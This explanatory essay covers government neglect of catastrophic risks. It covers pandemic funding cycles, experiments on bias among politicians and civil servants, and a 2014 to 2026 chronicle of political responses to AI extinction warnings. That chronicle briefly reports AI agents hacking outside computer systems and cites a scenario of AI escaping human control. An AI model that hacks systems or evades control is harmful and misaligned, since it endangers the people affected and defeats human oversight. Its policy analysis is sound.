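Public health specialists describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding surges after an outbreak and dwindles as the danger fades from view. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the CDC's main grants for state and local emergency preparedness reached about $940 million a year. By 2020 they had fallen to $675 million, a cut of about half after inflation. Federal grants to prepare hospitals fell from $515 million in the early 2000s to about $275 million. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the CDC was planning to scale back its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries.

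Some decline in spending after a crisis is sensible, because a government need not buy the same equipment every year, but laboratories and trained staff need steady funding. British spending on research projects that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic arrived averaged only £380,000 a year between 2009 and January 2020, according to Hallett. In 2016 an international commission estimated that better preparation would cost the world about $4.5 billion a year, while pandemics would cost it more than $60 billion a year on average. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5% of the losses.

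Fading memory is one explanation for the neglect. Another is the 2008 recession, which forced cuts in many programmes and helped eliminate more than 50,000 jobs in local health departments. Politicians also had little to gain from maintaining unused capacity if voters reward relief more than prevention.

Forgetting does not easily explain US pandemic policy since Covid-19. In 2022 President Joe Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, less than 2% of what the government had spent on Covid-19 relief. Congress did not provide the money, although the virus was still killing thousands of Americans a month. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the type that had protected most Americans from Covid-19, and in January 2026 the United States left WHO. People remembered the pandemic vividly, but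 many resented the lockdowns, school closures and vaccine mandates. A recent catastrophe can evidently make precautions less popular if people disliked the response.

Britain held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, its first on that scale since Cygnus. On May 20, 2025, WHO's member states adopted the first Pandemic Agreement, which will bind the countries that ratify it. But governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for samples, while richer countries with large drug industries are wary of strict obligations on manufacturers.

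Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026. WHO appealed to heads of government the next month in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), and in September Health Policy Watch reported in *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that one of the agreement's architects feared further delay. By November, governments were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Waning attention may have weakened the pressure to compromise, but the negotiators are divided over who will get the vaccines, and they would have to settle that even if everyone expected another pandemic.

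## Since 2017: Experiments and interviews with politicians and civil servants

Government records show what officials did about pandemics, but seldom how likely they privately thought one was. Experiments can test such judgements directly, but psychologists have run most of them on students and the public. Officials could plausibly do better than these groups, because they have staff, experience and strong reasons to get things right. They could also do worse, since they work under time pressure and the confidence that helps politicians win elections may make them slow to doubt themselves.

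### Members of parliament in three countries

For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the same problems to politicians and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In 2014, 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens answered a version of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme. The outcomes are identical, so the wording should not affect how many people choose the gamble.

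In 2015, up to 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens took three more tests. In the first, on sunk costs (past spending that nobody can recover), they decided whether to put another $100 million into a business loan programme that had lost money. In the second, they chose between two economic plans, one of which the researchers described as the status quo. In the third, they chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. The study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives the results.

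| Result | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose the gamble when the options described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble when the options described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the plan described as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

Sheffer and colleagues concluded that politicians are at least as prone to these errors as other people. The disease problem supports this well, since its wording changed politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. The 29 Israeli politicians were the only group in which the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

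Politicians also showed a fairly clear preference for the status quo. They chose a plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit 69% of the time when it was labeled the status quo, and 34% of the time when the alternative was. Some attachment to current policy is sensible, since change is costly and can go wrong, but that probably doesn't fully explain why the label about doubled the plan's support. Politicians were hardly more attached to the status quo than citizens were, and most of the difference came from the 74 Canadians.

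The loan programme is weaker evidence of bias. Officials in the story predicted that the extra $100 million would bring back either $150 million or $300 million, depending on the version. Anyone who believed them had good reason to vote yes, whatever had happened to the earlier money. If politicians were trying to justify past losses, more of them should have voted yes when the losses were larger. But 81% voted yes after a $200 million loss and 86% after a $50 million one, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians may simply have trusted the department's forecast more than citizens did.

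In the community centre test, the average politician required a return of roughly 27% a year to wait. At that rate, a benefit due in ten years is worth about 9% as much as the same benefit today. Citizens were just as impatient. Politicians required $14.65 million when an election was mentioned and $14.0 million when it was not, but this difference could be due to chance. It was larger among politicians with safer seats, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of losing office caused it. The test is weak evidence against an effect of real elections, because nobody can lose a seat in an imaginary one.

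Conservatives were underrepresented among the Canadian politicians interviewed in 2015, making up 22% of them while holding 54% of the seats in the House of Commons. The politicians were also older than the citizens and more often male, but comparing them with citizens of similar age and sex made little difference to the results.

Politicians can be more patient on other people's behalf. In *Politicians’ Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) let 423 German legislators decide which payment options a citizen could choose from. More than half removed options that paid more at first but less in total. The legislators' judgements largely matched those of the public. The paper also cites a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, which found that elites and the public often differ less than people believe. This makes it more reasonable to apply findings about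 the public to officials until someone tests officials directly.

### Local politicians in the Netherlands and France

In 2017, researchers tested whether 211 Dutch councillors judged probability by resemblance, as people had in the engineer and lawyer experiment. The councillors read a description of Vera that suggested she was a feminist, then ranked how likely she was to be a bank employee, a feminist, or both. Of the 186 who gave a usable ranking, 72% committed the conjunction fallacy by putting "both" above at least one of its parts. But the researchers did not find the same error in a question about terrorism. Councillors correctly thought their town was more likely to make national headlines for any reason than because of a terrorist attack.

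In another question, closer to disaster planning, one group estimated the chance of an earthquake in the province of Groningen, and another estimated the chance of a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern Netherlands. The first group gave somewhat higher figures, although the researchers regarded Groningen as part of the larger area. This may not be an error, because gas extraction causes Groningen's earthquakes, and a careful councillor might not call them natural disasters.

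The Dutch researchers also tested scope insensitivity. Councillors who read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their town considered the problem as important as those who read about 53 did, and set aside no less money for it. When asked directly, they agreed that the budget should depend on the number of people, which suggests that their answers did not reflect a considered view that numbers are irrelevant. But the larger number was only 2.3 times the smaller, and with about 105 councillors in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest difference in budgets. Councillors with more experience or education did no better on any of the questions.

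Politicians may also be wrong about what voters want. In *Representative policymakers?*, Brunetti and Pourieux (2026) asked 760 local politicians and 655 other people in France to set a tax rate for a group of citizens. Both groups responded to information about the citizens' preferred rates but often chose different ones, mostly because of their own beliefs. The politicians tended to think that citizens wanted lower taxes, and they were more confident in their beliefs than the other participants. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the two groups behaved similarly. An official could therefore judge a danger correctly but still reject a precaution because they wrongly think voters won't pay for it.

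### How civil servants read evidence

Ministers depend on civil servants to interpret evidence for them. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DfID). Some of them saw results from a trial of a skin cream, adapted from an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. In the original experiment, 223 users of the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. A smaller share of users improved (75%) than of non-users (84%), but readers can miss this because 223 is the largest number. Other staff saw the same numbers presented as the effect of minimum wages on poor people's incomes.

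The staff read the skin cream results correctly 65% of the time but the minimum wage results only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the data showed that minimum wages reduced poor people's incomes, the strongest supporters of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people with neutral views. When the data showed the reverse, those who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly. Political views had no such effect on answers about the cream.

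This is good evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. But an effect of six or seven points among people with extreme views cannot explain most of the 20-point gap between the two questions. The minimum wage question was also more complicated, with details about migration and the movement of capital, so ordinary confusion may have caused some of the extra mistakes.

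Banuri and colleagues also used the disease problem, with 12,000 people at risk. Only 22% of staff chose the gamble when the options were worded as lives saved, compared with 65% when they were worded as deaths. The lives-saved version left out what would happen to everyone else, so some staff may have read "4,000 people will be saved" as "at least 4,000", which would be a sensible reason to prefer the certain option. The gamble's one-in-three odds are also far higher than those of most catastrophes, and people often treat very small probabilities differently, so the result is a poor guide to how officials would respond to a 1% risk.

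In *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* (2016), Dercon cautioned that the results did not mean the organisations were biased. Organisations check their staff's work, and discussion can correct some mistakes, so individual errors need not become government policy. The researchers tested the effect of discussion with 81 DfID economists, who answered alone in the morning and in pairs that afternoon. Accuracy on the data questions rose by 12%, though part of the gain may have come from seeing the problem twice. According to a World Bank brief, discussion also removed a sunk-cost bias completely. It did not reduce the effect of wording in the disease problem, probably because neither partner could point to a right answer. Warnings of unprecedented catastrophes may be similarly hard to settle by discussion.

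Officials learn from evidence when they have it. *How Research Affects Policy* reports that leaders of Brazilian municipalities wanted to see research and changed their beliefs about early childhood programmes after reading it. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List found that policymakers were too optimistic about a programme that did not work, but adjusted their views when they saw the results. Officials in both studies had trial results to read, but nobody can supply such results for a catastrophe that has never happened.

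### Large programmes and simple decision aids

The most direct evidence on scope insensitivity among officials comes from a study of US federal staff. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested 191 mostly senior staff whose jobs involved evidence about government programmes. Each participant read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and gave the highest cost at which each programme would be worth funding. The researchers randomly varied the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the programme achieved its real goal or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement. Multiplied together, these differences meant that one programme's impact could be up to 1,000 times another's.

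They measure sensitivity by the exponent *a*, as in the scope experiments on the public; *a* is 1 when value rises in proportion to impact. The officials' exponent was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as highly. For the number of people reached, considered separately, the exponent was 0.24.

Toma and Bell then tried two decision aids. One displayed a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme side by side. The other was a calculator that converted each possible budget into an annual cost per person helped, using only information that participants already had. They also tested 500 members of the public and collected some of their answers with both aids at once.

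| Presentation | Officials' sensitivity | Public's sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Cost per person helped | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Both aids | not tested | 0.60 |

With the side-by-side comparison, officials valued a programme with 1,000 times the impact about 60 times as highly. This is a large improvement for such a simple change, though still far from proportional. The improvement disappeared when officials went back to judging programmes without an aid, so a government would have to build the aids into its forms and procedures instead of relying on a training day.

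As with the public, limited budgets and doubts about very large programmes could explain some of this insensitivity. Officials may also benefit from launching a programme whatever its size. But these reasons are unlikely to explain all of it, because rearranging the same information changed the answers so much. Officials judging programmes in their own field were also more sensitive to impact, which suggests that the insensitivity was partly due to the difficulty of the task.

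The aids mainly reduced what officials would pay for weak programmes and barely changed the value they placed on the strongest ones. For catastrophic risks, similar aids might help officials see that a minor precaution is poor value, freeing some money, without making them willing to spend more on the gravest dangers. The experiment also concerned benefits that officials could easily imagine, and only 13% of those invited took part. The participants were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues, so the average official may be less sensitive still.

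### Interviews about AI and biotechnology

Experiments can measure a bias, but they don't show what officials themselves think stands in their way. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and campaign groups. The researchers grouped what they heard into four themes:

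- scepticism that existing policies could cope with a global catastrophe
- realism about international rivalry and short-term incentives
- influence, or the belief that individual officials could still improve policy
- governance outside government, through bodies such as research funders and companies

Several interviewees thought that governments act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought its approach to security only after September 11, 2001, and feared that the same would happen with pandemics. An author of AI policy was unsure how governments would respond to a major international crisis involving AI.

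Most of the obstacles they described were organisational or political. Public health agencies struggled to get steady funding, and international civil servants had to follow their member states' instructions. One former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", with no time to think beyond the next task. Another interviewee pointed out that if a health ministry asked for "preparedness" money, the finance ministry would have no standard definition of the word and would want to know the return.

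Nathan and Hyams identified no new obstacles in individual judgement. This is weak evidence against bias, because people rarely notice their own biases and are more likely to mention a lack of funding. The researchers also found their sixteen interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and not all of them worked directly on catastrophic risks, so the interviews cannot show how common a view is among officials.

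Two interviewees came close to describing the absurdity heuristic. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and would seem "too far out" to officials who manage risks, and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within three to five years people could mention the subject to a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Both were guessing at other people's reactions. The second was also worried about reputation, as were the academics Critch recalled, and that worry is different from finding the danger absurd.

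Officials could still make progress when they found the right person and the right words. One interviewee persuaded an aide to a member of Congress, and together they changed a few words in a directive. The change sent significant funding to research on the ethics of one such risk, though the member apparently neither understood nor cared about the issue.

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in 2025. The officials expected harms such as surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Support for regulation grew between the two surveys, particularly among Republicans. ChatGPT may have increased support by making AI easier to picture, as the availability heuristic would predict, but it was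 also real evidence of what AI could do. Attitude surveys like this one cannot separate these two effects.

### Testing normalcy bias and the absurdity heuristic

No published study appears to have tested whether officials show normalcy bias or use the absurdity heuristic when they face an unprecedented risk. The status quo experiment comes closest to testing normalcy bias, but preferring the current policy is different from expecting current conditions to last.

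An official may rightly think that an outlandish danger is less likely than a flood, so a low estimate alone does not show bias. Researchers could instead test for bias by measuring how far officials change their estimates when given new evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is eight times as likely if a danger is real should multiply the odds of that danger by eight, whatever they were before. An official who starts at 20% should move to 67%. One who starts at 1% should move to about 7.5%, and so can take the evidence into account and still be doubtful.

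Suppose 800 officials each read about an invented mould that would cause $10 billion of damage. Half read that it destroys wheat, and half read that it dissolves road surfaces, which sounds much stranger. Within each half, some read that such an outbreak has happened before, and the others read that it never has. All of them estimate the probability of an outbreak, then see two laboratory results in random order and revise their estimate after each. One result is eight times as likely if an outbreak is coming, and the other is eight times as likely if none is.

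The two results cancel out, so officials should end with the same estimate they started with. Normalcy bias would leave them with a lower one, especially if there had never been such an outbreak before. General caution about laboratory evidence would not lower the estimate, because it would weaken both results equally. If officials use the absurdity heuristic, the alarming result should change their odds less for the road mould than for the wheat mould. But they might reasonably trust the laboratory less on a subject as strange as road mould, so the researchers should also ask how reliable they think each result is and use those answers in the calculation.

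Finally, the officials would decide whether to buy a precaution that costs $200 million and would prevent all the damage. By the cost-loss rule, it is worth buying if the probability exceeds 2%. An official who puts the probability at 7% and still refuses must have a reason other than the probability. To test one possible reason, the researchers could tell half the officials that voters would learn of the decision before the next election, and the other half that it would stay secret for 20 years.

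With 400 officials reading about each mould, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. At Toma and Bell's response rate, the researchers would need to invite more than 6,000 people. They could recruit some of them through the University of Warwick's *Policymakers Lab*, a panel of politicians and public servants who answer short surveys for researchers. A survey would still leave out the months of meetings and advice that precede a real decision. A government could include some of that process by adding the same questions to a national exercise like Cygnus, in which officials work with their usual colleagues.

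## 2014 to 2026: How officials responded to AI extinction warnings

For about a decade, officials have responded publicly to warnings that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of machines that could outsmart their makers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes their statement that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

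President Barack Obama joked to *Wired* about the danger of AI, saying that someone should stay "close to the power cord". His administration's 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that fears of superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". Officials accepted the prevailing expert view that AI able to match people at most tasks was at least decades away, and concluded that the best preparation was to deal with the milder risks of existing systems.

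### 2023: From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Officials heard much more about extinction risk from AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. That month a reporter at a White House briefing asked about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die unless development stopped. Other reporters laughed, and the press secretary joked about the reporter's delivery before describing the government's existing work on AI risks.

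In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not said what was. Two weeks later, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

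Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the statement in her annual speech that September. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October and said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this and that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate.

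Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction. In a speech in London on the first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, acknowledged threats that "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She argued that governments should also treat existing harms as existential for the people who suffer them, such as an elderly patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

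Several governments took practical steps. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety tests to the government. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including possible loss of control.

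The US Senate spent much of this period gathering advice. From September 2023 its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held eight forums for senators, one of them on "doomsday scenarios". At the first, he asked almost two dozen executives, campaigners and sceptics whether government should help oversee AI, and "every single person raised their hand" (Fortune, 2024). In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators sent their recommendations to the Senate's committees, which had to work out what was possible. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer's decision to do much of this work in private was a serious mistake. They had objected at the time, though they supported his effort to win votes from both parties.

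### 2024 and 2025: Stalled bills and the Paris summit

One of the more modest bills would have written the new US AI Safety Institute into law. It had industry support and backers in both parties, but in late 2024 a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, kept it and similar measures out of larger bills that Congress had to pass. Axios (2024) reported that Cruz saw them as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. Cruz had earlier proposed replacing the institute bill with a ten-year ban on anything like Biden's AI order, but no other senator supported the amendment.

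In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

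In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The next international summit, in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit, and its hosts gave much more attention to investment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain's government said the text did too little on national security and global governance. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

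Brookings published a defence of this change of priorities that July. It described policymakers as inclined to dismiss extinction as "overblown and speculative" and argued that, with limited resources, they were right to put more urgent harms first. It based this partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research as well as a human technician. That claim soon became outdated. By December 2026, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described the leading models as solving complex problems independently and writing their own internal code.

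Vance did not dismiss the danger entirely. In a May 2025 interview with The New York Times, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Asked whether the United States should pause if that began to happen, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. Members of both parties shared the concern about China. In November 2025 the Democratic senator Chris Coons and the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on keeping America's lead in AI. Coons said the country's "prosperity and safety" depended on winning the race (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025).

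### June 2026: Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration opposed new regulation, but in June 2026 it began supervising the release of new models. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

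Some Democrats objected to how the administration was using its power, and on August 4 Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators asked it to explain its decisions. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) called the oversight unpredictable and the standards for judging a model's risk to national security opaque. The June measures show that the administration could act against an AI company within days, without waiting for Congress. Because the dispute was about national security, the measures are not evidence that the administration accepted the extinction warnings.

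### September 2026: The warnings reach Congress

By early September, AI agents had hacked into outside computer systems, and some members of Congress were looking for a response. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the speakers were to include Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. House Democrats were also preparing for an AI committee with the power to compel testimony, in case they won the November elections.

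On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed and said the company did not yet have a plan. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

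Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action, most of them Democrats and a handful Republicans. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, posted that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026).

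House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was among the most senior politicians to respond. According to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026), he called for "decisive action now" to slow AI development and pointed out that AI companies' chief executives had recently acknowledged the need to slow down. That week, the European Commission called for global rules before a planned meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

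The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that anyone who made such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker may have been relying on the absurdity heuristic, but gave too few reasons to be sure. The lawmaker also agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee, which could "do that work for me".

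When Coxon resigned, the House was in recess. It was due to sit for only four more days before the election on November 3, then take another six weeks off, so many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York said it should be a top priority for the next Congress and that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Democrats controlled neither chamber and could not schedule a vote themselves, so they lost little by postponing the matter and could campaign on it.

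### The bills already available

Congress already had several proposals to consider. Blumenthal, who in 2023 had wondered whether Altman's fears were about jobs, had introduced a bill with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley in September 2025 to test AI systems for dangers including loss of control. The bill had waited almost a year when the two senators pressed their leaders for a vote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They said that recent hacks by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

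The main proposals in mid-September differed widely in strength.

| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers would publish safety frameworks covering "catastrophic risk", and Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department would test advanced AI |
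| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Powerful models would need a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Developers would have to pause advanced AI, and superintelligence would be illegal |
| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Not yet public, but based on an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability |

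Sanders and Casar had announced their bill but not yet introduced it. The other bills had sponsors from both parties, which matters because most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. But their supporters disagreed about what the law should do. Trahan said her bill with Obernolte should "just be the start". Some safety campaigners and Democrats disliked it because it would override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Moran, who sponsored the kill switch proposal, also wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

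Hawley described his bill as a way to make permanent what the government was already partly doing. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said he was glad the administration was testing some models informally but wanted "a little more process around it". His bill would therefore have been a fairly small step from existing practice, which makes its long wait for a vote harder to explain by cost alone.

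### Trump and Sacks reject the warnings

On September 10, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Trump worried about losing to China. Trump said the United States was about a year ahead and would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win.

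Four days later, Trump posted a series of messages on Truth Social, his social network. He called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia, and accused Democrats of stoking the fear. He asked why the leaders of an industry would seek regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The claim had some basis, since the government had used export controls against Anthropic in June.

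Trump repeated the message that day in a phone call to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, he assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had supported rapid AI development from the start, but now saw the boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him credit for it.

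David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, had previously described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After the September warnings, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election and with competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. However, fears of extinction from AI were much older than the 2026 campaign.

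Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax". He still wanted the industry to take the lead by working out its own rules in a joint effort like the Manhattan Project. Congress could then write some of those rules into law, with penalties for companies that broke them.

### The reasons congressional leaders gave

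Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said fears of extinction were overstated. He argued that the companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under an official moratorium. But a voluntary slowdown would give up the same lead, and a company that slowed down alone could also lose customers to its American rivals. Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and said he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House.

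Republican leaders in the Senate spoke more about the timetable. Thune, the majority leader, thought his bill with Klobuchar was the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would advance "with everything going on right now". John Barrasso, his deputy, could not see any proposal reaching a vote in the few days available, given the Senate's other priorities. Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, said his staff were working hard on possible legislation, but he doubted the parties would agree. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15.

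Other Republicans distrusted the companies. In Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026), Cruz said that much of the alarm looked like "rent-seeking", meaning an attempt by large AI companies to profit from government rules that would keep new rivals out. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that when businesses asked him for regulation while he was governor, they meant "I don't want any competition". Scott added that people with families should not be building something that would kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products. He opposed a slowdown because China was not slowing down, but wanted engineers to put more of their effort into safety.

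Cruz had not rejected all regulation. A few days after Coxon's post, he spoke on the television programme *The View* about legislation to deal with AI's "catastrophic risks". A politician can consistently want some rules and distrust the companies that ask for them. But while the companies' requests for regulation made Trump, Cruz and Scott suspicious, the Ohio Democrat Greg Landsman found the case for action "so straightforward" because everyone, "including the industry", wanted regulation.

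Some members privately disliked proposals for a special committee because it might take work away from committees they already sat on. Most of Solender's sources still thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of success.

### November 2026: The midterms and a select committee

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. In exit polls, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though the question did not separate fear of extinction from concerns such as electricity bills. The new Congress would not meet until January. In the meantime, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. He made AI regulation a key part of his campaign, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026).

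John Hickenlooper, a newly re-elected senator from Colorado, tried to get commitments from both candidates for leader. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he supported racing China but wanted to regulate the most advanced models as strictly as nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. He also questioned whether AI needed "unlimited" self-improvement. On November 19 he wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked the next leader to have a plan ready on the first day, including outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also asked senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, so that the systems could not advance "beyond our ability to control them".

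Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee, a panel set up for one subject and separate from the Senate's permanent committees. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already written to Thune and Schumer in September to request one. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* cited both Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's response. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on September 29, arguing that Congress needed one panel to coordinate its work (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to quickly set limits on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

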